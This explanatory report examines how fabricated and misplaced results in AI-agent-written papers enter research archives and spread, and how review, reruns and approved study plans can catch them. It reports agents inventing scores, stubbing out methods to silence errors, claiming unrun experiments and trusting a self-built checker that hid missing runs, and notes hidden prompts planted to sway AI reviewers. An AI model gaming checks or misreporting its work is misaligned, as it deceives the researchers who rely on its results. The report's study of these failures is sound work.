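Agents that run on the same model may well make the same mistake separately, even without copying code. Wang describes a task on which three attempts with similar neural networks all ran out of time. The curator treated them as one failed approach, because they had a common cause, and suggested a much simpler calculation. The next agent used it and solved the task. If the curator had counted three independent failures, the task might have looked hopeless.

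An archive that permanently ruled out every idea after one failure would lose 6 of the 20 good ones. Retesting all 82 failures would recover an average of 4.2 good ideas but also pass 3.8 bad ones. Retesting a failed idea has about a 5% chance of showing correctly that it works (6/82 × 0.7), compared with 14% for testing a new idea (0.2 × 0.7). If both tests take the same resources, the agent should try new ideas first and return to the failed ones when it runs out or has a better test.

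The 20% starting chance is probably too high. The system in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) tried about ten ideas for each paper it started from and found one that worked, and DeepScientist's rate was about 2%. One failed test lowers a 2% chance to 0.6%, and a second test is then rarely worth the money.

But many tests are much worse than the one in the example. Experts who examined 300 of DeepScientist's failed trials found that about 60% had ended early because of implementation errors. If a program crashes before it measures anything, the crash is almost no evidence about the idea. If 60% of the failures in an archive were crashes, and crashes affected good and bad ideas equally, the chance that a failed idea works would be 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 7.3%, or about 15%. This is about twice the 7.3% for an idea that failed a completed test, but an agent can't tell the two kinds of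 failure apart if the archive only records "failed".

Even a program that finishes may not have tested the intended idea. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts at autonomous research, three of which failed during implementation or evaluation. Its LessWrong version explains that when the systems ran into technical obstacles, they kept simplifying the program instead of fixing the cause. The result may then be about a simpler idea than the one in the plan. *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (2026) describes a simulation that reported a normal exit after a fatal error in its input.

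If a paper wrongly reports that a method fails, the mistake can last a long time in an archive, because agents that trust the paper won't run the experiment that would reveal it. Somebody who builds on a method that was wrongly reported to work may notice the mistake.

### What a negative result has to record

A later agent first needs to know whether an archived experiment tested its idea at all. To judge that, it needs a record of the original plan, the code that ran, the raw output and the reason the run ended. The agents in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) keep much of this. They save their plans before the experiments begin, list the software environment, and provide one program that regenerates the reported numbers without using AI again.

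The reader also has to estimate how often the test would miss a working idea, which was 30% in the example. The number of runs and the variation between them show how large an effect had to be for the experiment to detect it. Running the same test on a method already known to work also helps, because if that method fails too, the fault is probably in the test.

The conditions matter as well, because a result may not hold outside them. In Wang's fluid problems, a setting that was safe for smooth waves was too weak by 13 orders of magnitude for waves with a steep front. A record that called the setting "safe" or "unsafe" without describing the wave would have misled anyone working with the other kind.

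An agent has to know whether two failed attempts used the same code, data or language model to judge whether they are independent. The model's name and the date also help a stronger agent decide whether to try again, which is why Liu and colleagues suggest labelling ARA entries with the model.

An agent that drops an idea because of a recorded failure should say which record it relied on. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, notes that nobody has shown whether DeepScientist could undo the effects of a stored finding that turns out to be wrong. If a negative result is found to be faulty, a list of the ideas that agents dropped because of it would at least show which to reopen.

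## How do errors enter an archive and spread?

An archive spreads a false result only if one agent adds it and a later agent relies on it without noticing the mistake. This second step is called error propagation. Several groups have measured the first step in AI-written papers, but there is much less evidence on the second. Most of what we know about it comes from simple models and studies of human science.

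### Placeholders and made-up scores

Schmidgall and Moor describe invented results as arguably the most common problem they faced in developing AgentRxiv. Some came from the module that repairs broken code. It was meant to remove error messages, and it sometimes did this by replacing the core of the method with a placeholder. The program then ran without errors but no longer tested the idea. Reading the output logs didn't always reveal the problem, because some programs printed realistic accuracies they had generated at random.

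Other errors entered during writing. If the code kept crashing until the agents ran out of attempts, they usually admitted in the report that they hadn't tested the method properly. But some reports contained plausible numbers that no experiment had produced. Agents also described methods they had been forced to drop. For example, some plans relied on temperature sampling, a setting that makes a language model vary its answers, but certain OpenAI models don't allow it. The agents removed the setting to stop the error message, then wrote the paper as if they had used it.

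The manual checks on the published accuracies protected human readers, but a later agent could have read an invented score on the server before anyone looked at the code. Schmidgall and Moor say only that "a subset" of the papers had results that didn't match the experiment, so it's hard to guess how often this happened.

### Choosing the best-looking draft

AgentRxiv's writing module scores drafts on NeurIPS reviewing criteria and keeps the highest-scoring one. Schmidgall and Moor suspect that this encouraged invented results, because a draft that reports higher accuracy probably gets a better score.

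This can happen even if no part of the system aims to deceive. Suppose a system writes five drafts, each with an independent 10% chance of containing an invented result, and a draft with an invented result always outscores one without. The chance that the winning draft contains an invented result is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, so selection alone roughly quadruples the error rate. A scorer that compared each draft with the logs could lower the rate instead.

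Many other systems also let a language model decide what to keep. Komissarov and Ustyuzhanin found this in 33 of the 139 repositories they studied, and another 19 combined a language model with a programmed check. They note that The AI Scientist included a test comparing its automated reviewer's scores with human ratings of 500 conference papers, and that its successor dropped the test. Even close agreement with human ratings wouldn't show that an automated reviewer can spot invented results, since human reviewers often judge the text without rerunning anything.

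### How often do agent papers misreport results?

*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) gave ten machine-learning tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In eight, the agent reported results based on synthetic or placeholder data. This often happened after a program failed to run, and telling the agent not to fabricate results didn't prevent it. The sample is small, though, and the agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025.

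Invented results can also appear where few readers would look for them. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* describes papers whose main results were real but which mentioned extra experiments the system had never run, even though the writing agent had been told not to do this. The invented experiments were often in ablations and further analysis, which a later agent might well consult to decide which part of a method to keep.

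The largest recent test is by Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*. Scientists, most of them with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers, and nine agents wrote a paper on each. An AI judge then compared every paper with its code and logs. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed at least one integrity check:

| Problem | Papers affected |
|---|---|
| The paper doesn't match its code | 90 |
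| Reported numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 |
| The paper claims work that the agent didn't complete | 68 |
| The agent used held-out test data during development | 23 |
| Comparisons or conclusions are misleading | 21 |
| Results for the existing method are misreported | 15 |
| Results typed into the code are presented as computed | 2 |

In one case from the logs, a mistake survived repeated checking. Claude Fable 5 planned to run four groups of experiments at two settings, but its launch program included them at only one. It then wrote a program to check that everything had run, but based the check on the launch list instead of the original plan. The checker reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete, although four planned experiments were missing, and the agent kept trusting it in later reviews.

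The rates varied widely between agents. GPT-6 Astra failed on 4 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 11, while the other six agents failed on all 15. OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models each did better than the same company's older ones, so misreporting may well become less common.

GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, which is one reason to treat these results with caution. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers. Opus passed 12 of them, while Astra had passed 6. Opus also found OpenAI's agents the most reliable, so Astra's good result is probably not just a preference for its own work. The overall failure rate is less certain because it depends heavily on the judge.

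### Real numbers in the wrong place

Most of these errors were misplaced values rather than fabrications. Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked numbers from 18 of the papers by hand and found 53 that lacked support. Only 6 of them had no source in the agent's files. The other 47 were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. After adjustment for how the researchers had picked the numbers, these misplaced values made up 81% of the unsupported ones.

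One paper reported that a method multiplied the number of certain quantum operations by 1.57, but the matching value in the files was the number of seconds a step had taken. Other papers reported a standard deviation as a mean, or one run's result as the average of several runs.

Such errors could be especially hard to catch in an archive, because a cautious agent might search the original files for a surprising number before using it, find it there, and conclude that the claim is sound.

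There is also some evidence that agents are more honest than people expected. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes two projects for which seven of 11 people surveyed had predicted that the agents would cherry-pick their results, and four had predicted that they would misreport whether an experiment had succeeded. Instead, the agents gave up their initial, more attractive claims in favour of negative results, and supplied a script to reproduce every result. But in one of the resulting papers, the agents still argued from a handful of weak tests that no working detector could exist. A later agent could reproduce all of that paper's numbers and still accept its wrong conclusion.

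A later agent often lacks the material it needs to check earlier work. Ding and colleagues examined 24 research systems and found released code for 83% of them, but the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run for only 38%.

### One paper, ten earlier results

A low error rate in individual results can still mean a high error rate in papers that combine them. Suppose a paper relies on ten earlier results, and each has an independent 5% chance of being wrong. The chance that all ten are right is

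0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

or about 60%. With 20 results it would be 36%.

For agent papers, an error rate of 5% may be too low. In the two samples that Alfaqeeh and colleagues used to test their checking program, an estimated 23% and 31% of the numbers weren't traceable to the right source. If a quarter of results were wrong, the chance that all ten were right would be only about 6%. The real chance is probably higher, because a number from the wrong run may still be close to the correct one.

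The calculation also assumes that the paper needs all ten results, but it usually doesn't. A false claim in the introduction may do no harm, while a false claim about the method that the paper extends could ruin the paper.

The other assumption is that errors are independent, but in an archive they often won't be. If all ten results came from the same faulty program, they would be right or wrong together. With the same 5% error rate, the chance that all ten were right would rise from 60% to 95%. In the remaining 5% of cases, all ten would be wrong and would appear to confirm one another, so an agent that counts agreeing papers would be highly confident in the wrong results.

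### Does a false result multiply?

A second model describes how a single false result spreads. Suppose *k* later papers rely on it, and each catches the error with probability *c*. On average, *k*(1 − *c*) of them repeat it. If *k* further papers rely on each of those, the number of new papers with the error is multiplied by an average of *k*(1 − *c*) in every generation. As in an epidemic, the error tends to spread if this number is above 1 and to die out if it is below 1.

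| Papers that rely on each result (*k*) | Chance of catching the error (*c*) | *k*(1 − *c*) | Average number of papers that repeat the error within ten generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 31 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

A modest increase in checking, from 0.7 to 0.8, makes a large difference here because it moves the error below the threshold. Even above the threshold, a particular error may not spread. With *k* = 4 and *c* = 0.7, about 24% of false results are never repeated (0.7⁴). About 60%, including these, eventually die out, and the rest account for the growth.

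AgentRxiv gives a rough idea of *k*. In its single-laboratory experiment, agents read five archived papers for each project once there were five to read, which made 185 readings of 40 papers, or about 4.6 per paper. No one has measured what share of false results the agents caught. To keep errors from multiplying, they would have needed to catch more than 78% if they relied on everything they read, or about 46% if they relied on only two of every five papers.

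The model treats all papers alike, but an archive's search engine may return a few papers for almost every query and others for none. A false result in a paper that is often returned could therefore reach dozens of projects, even if the average paper reaches four.

The calculation also assumes that agents catch errors independently, but agents that run on the same language model may miss the same ones. Suppose every agent notices 70% of errors and no agent notices the other 30%. The average catch rate is still 70%, but the unnoticed errors now multiply by 4 in each generation instead of 1.2, while the others don't spread.

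A third assumption, that an agent that spots an error avoids it but doesn't tell anyone, makes the model overestimate how far errors spread. Suppose the four agents read the paper one after another, and the first to catch the error gets the paper withdrawn. The average number of papers that repeat the error would then be 0.3 + 0.3² + 0.3³ + 0.3⁴, or about 0.43, compared with 1.2 before. The agents are no better at noticing errors, but the withdrawal keeps later agents from repeating this one.

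### How a claim becomes a fact

Both models describe a result that nobody tests again. In their 2016 paper *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, Nissen, Magidson, Gross and Bergstrom modeled what happens when scientists keep testing a claim. Each published result raises or lowers the community's confidence in the claim, until confidence is high enough to accept it as fact or low enough to reject it. They found that false claims can often become accepted facts unless researchers publish enough of their negative results.

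Suppose an experiment gives a positive result for 80% of true claims and 5% of false ones. A positive result then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.80/0.05, or 16. A negative result divides the odds by 0.95/0.20, or 4.75. If 100 teams test a false claim, about 5 will get positive results and 95 will get negative ones. If all 100 publish, readers will rightly reject the claim.

Now suppose all 5 positive results appear in print, but only 5 of the 95 negative ones do. A reader who treats the published results as complete would multiply the odds that the claim is true by (16/4.75)⁵, or more than 400. A claim that began with a 10% chance of being true would now seem about 98% likely, even though every published result was reported honestly. About 9 of the 95 negative results would have to appear to cancel out the positive ones.

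Archives built for agents could do better than journals here, since some accept negative results on equal terms with positive ones. But that helps only if agents report their failures, and *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* found that they often hide them. Invented positive results would make things worse. Nissen and colleagues suggest making negative results easier to publish as a claim approaches acceptance, when one more failed test is most useful.

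A claim can also gain authority without any new tests. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), Steven Greenberg mapped 242 papers and 675 citations that dealt with one claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim was that patients' muscles produce beta amyloid, a protein better known from Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein injures the muscles.

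Greenberg found that the citations had distorted the evidence in three ways. Authors cited studies that supported the claim much more often than studies that weakened it. Review articles and other papers with no data of their own repeated the claim, which made its support look broader than it was. Some authors cited an earlier paper's hypothesis as though that paper had established it.

This is direct evidence that distortions spread between papers, but it all comes from human science long before research agents existed. The same could happen in an archive where agents read summaries and abstracts. An agent that cites a paper for a claim may be several steps away from the experiment, and each step is another chance for "may" to become "does". But an agent can open all the cited papers in minutes, which few human authors have time to do, though it's unclear whether agents usually do this.

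### Errors within a team of agents

People sometimes cite *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a 2025 paper by Kim, Gu and colleagues, as evidence that agents pass errors to one another. The paper compares single agents with several kinds of team on tasks such as financial analysis and web research. Teams of independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times relative to a single agent, and teams with a central coordinator amplified them 4.4 times.

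The independent agents didn't communicate, so the larger number can't come from agents copying each other's mistakes. The system combined their outputs without any agent checking them first. The coordinator did check outputs, which probably explains much of the difference.

The comparison somewhat supports the idea that errors do more damage when one agent's output is used unchecked. It doesn't show errors spreading between papers, because the agents worked on short tasks with no lasting archive and couldn't later build on a false result.

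### References to papers that don't exist

Invented references are easier to count than invented results, because a cited paper either exists or doesn't. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, two other preprint servers and a collection of journal articles. Some references failed to match any known work even before language models were widely used, mostly because of formatting problems, so the researchers counted only the increase since then. They estimate that authors added 146,932 invented references to these four collections in 2025.

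Smaller studies have found the same problem at conferences. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent event. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) identified 30 invented references in 14 papers. One reference gave a real paper's title and venue but listed the wrong authors, all well-known researchers in the field.

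These figures measure errors entering an archive, not spreading through it. They also come mostly from papers with human authors, who presumably used a language model and didn't check its output. Zhao and colleagues also found that 85.3% of the invented references in a set of biology preprints were still there when a journal published the paper. That finding also comes mostly from papers with human authors, and it shows errors surviving review within the same paper rather than spreading to others.

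Zhao and colleagues' closest evidence of spread comes from Google Scholar, an academic search engine that creates an entry for a cited work even if it can't find the work itself. They found a growing number of references that match no real publication but already appear in other papers' reference lists. A later author may have copied the reference from an earlier paper. Two authors could also have received the same reference independently, because language models tend to produce plausible titles. Either would increase the count, so a shared typing error or a nearby citation of the earlier paper would be better evidence of copying.

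Copying may also make invented references harder to detect. When Zhao and colleagues couldn't find a work in their databases, they accepted it as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing the same title. This is sensible for an obscure book, but an invented reference could also pass once enough authors had copied it. An agent that checks references this way would make the same mistake, and its own citation would make the reference look a little more real to the next agent.

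### Which papers a search puts first

An error spreads further if more agents find the paper that contains it. Some researchers have reported that search systems based on neural networks rank machine-written passages above human-written ones with much the same meaning, a tendency known as source bias. If machine-written papers also contain more errors, this bias would lead more agents to those errors.

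Search models seem to acquire their preference for machine-written text through training. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, compared human and machine versions of the same texts, including scientific ones. Models that had not been trained on examples of relevant results had no consistent preference. Training on MS MARCO, a widely used collection of search queries and relevant passages, shifted the rankings towards machine-written text in every setting they tested. Training on machine-written text produced a strong preference for it.

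*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text (2026)* offers an explanation for why search models can favor machine-written text. In the training examples, relevant passages may differ from irrelevant ones in style as well as content. The model learns to use style as a shortcut for judging relevance, and machine-written text has more of the style found in the relevant passages.

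Source bias can't favour machine-written papers within AgentRxiv, where every paper is machine-written. It matters more on a server like arXiv, which also hosts human-written papers. Suppose three later papers would normally rely on a false result (*k* = 3) and each has a 70% chance of catching the error (*c* = 0.7). Then *k*(1 − *c*), the average number of papers that repeat the error, is 0.9, and the error tends to die out. If a higher ranking brought in 20% more readers, *k* would rise to 3.6 and the product to 1.08, enough for the error to spread. These numbers are only illustrative, since the source-bias experiments measured rankings and didn't follow a false claim from one paper to the next.

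### A disease that doesn't exist

The clearest case of a false claim moving between papers began as a test. In early 2024, a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström invented a disease called bixonimania. According to Smithsonian magazine, the team described it in two blog posts and two preprints. The name given for the lead author translates roughly as "lying loser". Futurism reports that the papers also mentioned *Star Trek*, *The Simpsons* and *The Lord of the Rings*, so almost anyone who read them should have realised they were fake.

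Several AI systems nevertheless presented the disease as real, including Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and the search engine Perplexity. ChatGPT described the disease to the journal *Nature* as probably made up, then a few days later as real. OpenAI responded that its technology had become better at giving accurate medical information.

The chatbots' answers show a false claim passing from public sources to AI systems, but not from one paper to another. How much the preprints contributed is also uncertain, because the chatbots could have learned about the disease from the blog posts. Still, the case suggests that even an obvious error can be very unlikely to be caught. Agents that read a paper in full during a literature review might do better than a chatbot answering a quick question, but nobody has run the same test on them.

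The nursing website article *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India later cited the fake preprints as genuine sources in a paper in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed medical journal, which then retracted it. This is one case, and the researchers were human. They may have found the preprints through a chatbot or an ordinary search, or copied the reference from another source. The preprint server has since removed both preprints.

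## Can review keep a machine-written archive reliable?

Review can keep some errors out of a machine-written archive, but every method tried so far misses some of the errors that agents commonly make. Reading a paper can reveal contradictions in it, and rerunning its code can expose scores that no experiment produced. Correction after publication comes too late for agents that have already used the result, unless the archive can find the papers those agents wrote. A limit on submissions doesn't check results, though it may give reviewers more time to check them.

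### More papers than moderators can handle

The problem of volume is clearest at arXiv. Its volunteer moderators check only whether a paper fits the server and meets basic scholarly standards. This is much less than peer review, but even so it has become difficult.

| Month | Submissions to arXiv |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2025 | 26,646 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |
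| October 2026 | 42,152 |

Submissions to arXiv grew by about 30% in the year to September 2025 and by 51% the following year. Most of these figures come from arXiv's announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), which also reports that the September 2026 papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets. The September 2025 figure comes from a Polish news article, RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?*, and the October figure from Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). None of these figures measures how many papers AI systems wrote, but Boboris says AI tools are helping to drive the increase, and The Insider reports that submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence section rose more than sixfold in two years.

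Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two new papers per calendar month and three under consideration at once. Boboris calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Gault (2026) reported for 404 Media that Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, blames a fairly small group of authors for taking up much of the moderators' time with low-quality papers. Other authors can wait days or weeks as a result.

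According to The Insider, rejected papers count towards the limit of two a month, because moderators have to look at them too. A paper with several authors counts only for the person who uploads it, so five colleagues who took turns could still post ten papers a month. A single uploader would need almost seven years to post the 166 papers that the FARS system wrote in about 17 days.

The October total was a record despite the cap, but October is a day longer than September. Submissions per day rose only about 1%, from 1,345 to 1,360. One month of data is too little to tell whether the cap slowed growth, especially without knowing how much submissions usually change between September and October.

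### A ban for obvious carelessness

In May 2026, arXiv announced one-year bans for authors who submit AI output they clearly haven't checked. The standard is "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", according to arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson (CERN Courier, 2026). Such evidence includes references to nonexistent papers and leftover chatbot remarks, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers.

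A moderator has to flag the evidence and a section chair has to confirm it, according to ETV Bharat (2026). Authors can appeal. After the year ends, arXiv will take their new papers only if a peer-reviewed journal or conference has accepted them. Dietterich's reasoning, as Maruccia reports in TechSpot, is that such evidence may cast doubt on the whole paper.

This seems fair, since an author who didn't notice a chatbot's remark probably didn't check the results either. But the rule can catch only careless authors. An agent that looks up every reference and deletes stray remarks could still report a made-up accuracy figure, and those checks would make its paper look cleaner. The Decoder reports that some researchers have also worried about selective enforcement and about people falsely listing others as co-authors. Research-integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors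 submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) doubt that arXiv can police the rule at its current scale.

### AI reviewers and invented papers

AI reviewers can at least keep up with the volume. On aiXiv, one of the servers for both people and agents, an author submits a proposal or a finished paper, several AI agents review it, and the author revises it and can repeat the cycle. Its developers report that AI-generated proposals and papers improved significantly over these rounds.

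Reviewing a proposal is especially useful because the author can still change a bad experiment before running it. Improvement is harder to define for a finished paper. A revision can make the text clearer and answer every objection without making the result any more likely to be true, and an AI judge may well rate the paper higher for the better text.

*BadScientist* (2025) tested AI reviewers on papers that an agent wrote without running any experiments. The agent used presentation tricks, such as reporting very large gains or choosing weak methods for comparison. With the most successful approach, the reviewers accepted as many as 82% of the papers. They often noticed signs of fabrication but still scored the papers high enough to accept.

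An archive could reject any paper suspected of fabrication, however high its score. That would help only if the suspicions were reliable. In *BadScientist*, reviewers were barely better than chance at telling fabricated papers from real ones, even with countermeasures, so a strict rule would presumably reject many honest papers too.

### Where AI and human reviewers disagreed

The Agents4Science conference of October 2025 used AI to review real submissions. AI systems had to be the main authors, and people could be co-authors. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers rejected 62 of the 315 papers as incomplete and that three language models scored the other 253 from 1 to 6. The 79 papers with an average score of at least 4 went to a human expert who couldn't see the AI reviews. The organisers then accepted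 48 papers based on both the AI and human reviews.

The three models had very different standards:

| AI reviewer | Average score it gave | Average difference from the human score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

A difference of 2.73 is more than half the scale. Because the organisers averaged the scores, a high score from Gemini could help a paper meet the threshold. A 6 from Gemini and a 3 from each of the others would have been enough. One paper was groundbreaking and "technically flawless", according to Gemini's review, but the human reviewer suspected that the authors either hadn't finished the experiments or had reported only the good results.

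The differences in the last column cover only the 79 papers that went to a human. These papers got through because the AI reviewers rated them highly, so they probably include a disproportionate number of overrated papers. The gap might have been smaller across all 253. No expert reviewed the other 174, so we don't know how many good papers the AI reviewers rejected. Each reviewed paper got only one human score, so we also don't know how much two experts would have disagreed.

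The AI reviewers found real mistakes. All three noticed that one paper's abstract and main text disagreed, including about which gene best predicted how patients would fare. In another paper, a reviewer spotted that a statistic was 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in a table. A careful reader can find contradictions like these without opening the code.

A separate program searched the web for every reference and found no suspicious ones in 111 papers, or 44%. Each of the others had at least one reference the program couldn't match, though some of those references may have been real. Another program found two papers with hidden instructions meant to manipulate the AI reviewers, and the organisers accepted neither. According to The Decoder, the Japanese newspaper *Nikkei* found hidden prompts outside experimental conferences too, in 17 arXiv preprints, including phrases such as "only positive review".

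### How much does text review clean up?

A reviewer can catch most bad papers and still do little for an archive if it also rejects most good ones. The text-only referees at the Journal of Agent Research objected to 11 of 16 broken drafts and to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. Suppose an archive received 1,000 papers, 250 of them seriously flawed, and used referees with those rates:

| | Submitted | Rejected | Accepted |
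|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed papers | 250 | 172 | 78 |
| Sound papers | 750 | 469 | 281 |
| Share that are flawed | 25% | 27% | 22% |

The archive would reject almost two-thirds of its submissions to lower the share of flawed papers from 25% to 22%. Ordinary sound papers would probably be rejected less often than the corrected drafts were, because those drafts openly described a limitation and the referees criticized it. But the example shows why counting the flaws a reviewer finds is of little use without also counting its false alarms.

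### Running the code again

Execution-based review means rerunning a paper's code on its data and comparing the output with what the paper reports. If an agent made up a score while writing, the code won't produce it. A rerun can also expose a number taken from the wrong experiment, provided the reviewer traces each number to the run it is supposed to describe. Running code can settle arguments that referees can't settle by reading, as it did at the Journal of Agent Research, where 77 of 156 major criticisms overturned a paper's main conclusion.

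However, a rerun repeats the original program's mistakes. Suppose a test has 500 questions and 200 of them leaked into the material a model trained on. The model answers all 200 correctly, along with 60% of the other 300, and scores

(200 + 180) / 500 = 76%

A reviewer who reruns the program gets 76% again and may take this as confirmation. To find out that the model's real accuracy is closer to 60%, the reviewer has to check whether the training material overlaps with the test, or try the model on new questions.

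Rerunning placeholder code may not expose it if the random seed is fixed. Some of AgentRxiv's faulty programs printed accuracies they had generated at random, and with a fixed seed, such a program would print the same "accuracy" every time. A rerun also can't help if the study measured the wrong thing, such as the length of the answers when the aim was to find out whether a method improves reasoning.

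Some projects cost far more to rerun than others. A complete AgentRxiv project cost about $2.30, so an archive could afford to repeat every project of that size. DeepScientist's experiments took 20,000 GPU hours, and an archive that couldn't pay for that again would have to rerun a sample of them or only the main result.

### A proof that passes but doesn't match

Mathematics has an unusually strict version of this check in Lean, but the proof Lean verifies may differ from the one in the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes such a case in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code didn't match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found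 two different proofs. A later agent that used an argument from the paper would be relying on something Lean hadn't checked.

thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that the three manuscripts OpenAI withdrew from its October collection all lacked Lean proofs. This is only weak evidence that Lean prevents errors. About 58% of the main results had no Lean version, so three withdrawals picked at random would all lack one about 20% of the time (0.58³ ≈ 0.20).

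### Deciding in advance what should be there

A careful reader and a successful rerun can both miss a fault when the information that would reveal it is missing. Suppose an agent plans 24 runs, four crash, and the paper reports an average of 75% from the other 20. Rerunning the code gives 75% again. If the four crashed runs would have averaged 45%, the average over all 24 would have been 70%, but the paper and files may contain no record of the crashes.

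Waks and Glocker (2026), in *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*, make the general argument with an example of two studies that produce identical packages of results, both missing the same file. The approved plan for the first study required the file as evidence for the main claim, while the plan for the second made it optional. The first study should fail review and the second should pass, but a reviewer who sees only the packages can't tell them apart. A more capable reviewer would have the same problem, since the information needed to distinguish them is in the plans.

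Their solution is a "study contract" that a person approves before the work begins. It fixes:

- the question and how broad a claim the study may make
- the data, including which part is for testing
- the methods to compare, the measures and the rule for deciding which method wins
- a list of every run that should take place
- the evidence that each claim needs
- who has the authority to approve the plan or an exception to it
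- which changes the agent may make along the way

The last item is there because research often has to change direction. An agent could stop a hopeless run early if the contract allowed it. A change outside the agreed rules would need new approval, and without that approval the result would count only as exploratory. The agent mustn't be able to edit the contract, approve its own plan or rewrite the record of what ran.

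Claude Fable 5 mistakenly checked its runs against its own launch list, which had only 41 of the 45 runs in the original plan. A contract could have caught this by fixing the list of runs in that plan.

Waks and Glocker tested the idea on eight pairs of study packages, each with a sound version and one with a deliberate fault. They gave the packages to 18 language models without the approved plan and told the models to abstain if they lacked information. Most models noticed faults that left a contradiction in the package. For example, 17 flagged a claim about the outside world that rested only on internal tests, and 17 noticed that the methods being compared had received unequal resources. But only two noticed that a study's data split was never described, and only one noticed a missing results file.

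None of the models declared a faulty package sound. They mostly abstained, as instructed. They were also cautious about sound packages, giving them a clear pass in only 74 of 144 judgments. An archive that admitted only papers with a clear pass would have held back about half of the sound ones.

A simple program with access to the plans caught all eight faults and raised no false alarms. It also had a rule written for the specific fault in each package, so this result doesn't show that it was a better reviewer. Waks and Glocker wrote all the examples themselves. They say a fair test would give both kinds of reviewer the same information, but they haven't run one.

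Human approval could also become a bottleneck. A system as fast as FARS would need someone to approve nearly ten plans a day, and a person who approves them without much thought adds little protection. Waks and Glocker also raise the risk that agents rewarded for keeping to their contracts might propose trivial studies that are easy to complete. A study can also follow its contract exactly and still be wrong, for instance if the approved test set had already leaked.

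The comparison below is a rough judgment based on the cases above, because nobody has tested all three methods on the same papers.

| Fault | Reading the text | Rerunning the code | Checking against an approved plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper contradicts itself | Often finds it | May show which number is right | Finds it only if the plan covers the point |
| A score has no experiment behind it | Rarely finds it | Finds it, unless the code makes up the score | Finds it if the plan requires the raw output |
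| Planned runs are missing | Rarely finds it | Misses it | Finds it |
| Test answers leaked into training | Rarely finds it | Misses it without a further check | Finds it only if the plan requires a check |
| The study asks the wrong question | Sometimes finds it | Misses it | Depends on the person who approves the plan |

### When a paper turns out to be wrong

Some errors will get through any of these checks, so an archive also needs a way to correct papers that agents have already used. Removing a faulty paper from search results stops new readers from finding it, which lowers *k* in the model of error spread (the number of later papers that rely on the result). However, it doesn't correct the papers that already rely on that result.

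To find the later papers affected by an error, an archive would need a record of what each paper relied on. A reference list is a poor record of this because it doesn't distinguish results the whole paper depends on from passing mentions. Each new paper could instead state which earlier results it used and for what.

Suppose paper A reports that a new method raises accuracy from 70% to 78%. Paper B improves on A's method, paper C mentions A in its introduction, and paper D builds on B. If A turns out to have used leaked test answers, the archive could proceed like this:

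1. Mark A as withdrawn, with the reason, and stop recommending it to agents.
2. Warn readers of B that it relies on A, and rerun B's experiments with a clean test.
3. Add a note to the reference in C, whose conclusions don't depend on A.
4. Wait for the result from B. If B's method still works, D needs no change. If it doesn't, repeat the process for D.

Withdrawing every paper downstream of A would be simpler but would throw away good results. Someone would also have to confirm the problem with A first, because a single false accusation could cast doubt on dozens of papers. Keeping A visible, with a clear warning, would let later agents learn from the mistake.

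No agent archive yet appears to both notify agents that have already downloaded a retracted paper and trace the later papers that build on it. OpenAI's collection records corrections and removals, but an agent that downloaded a manuscript the day before a change isn't notified. arXiv keeps announced papers permanently. It can mark a paper as withdrawn or add a comment to its page, which helps people who return to the page. Agent alphaXiv came closest when its journal editor's warning led another agent to withdraw a paper, but that depended on the author reading the warning and acting on it. The project's ledger traced numbers back to files, but handling a retraction also requires tracing links between papers.

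Correction would also have to be fast. An AgentRxiv project took 1.36 hours on average, so a single laboratory running continuously could complete more than 120 projects in the week it might take a person to investigate a complaint. An archive could flag the disputed paper during the investigation to warn agents starting new projects. But even a prompt warning would miss agents that had used the result without citing it and models that had already trained on it.

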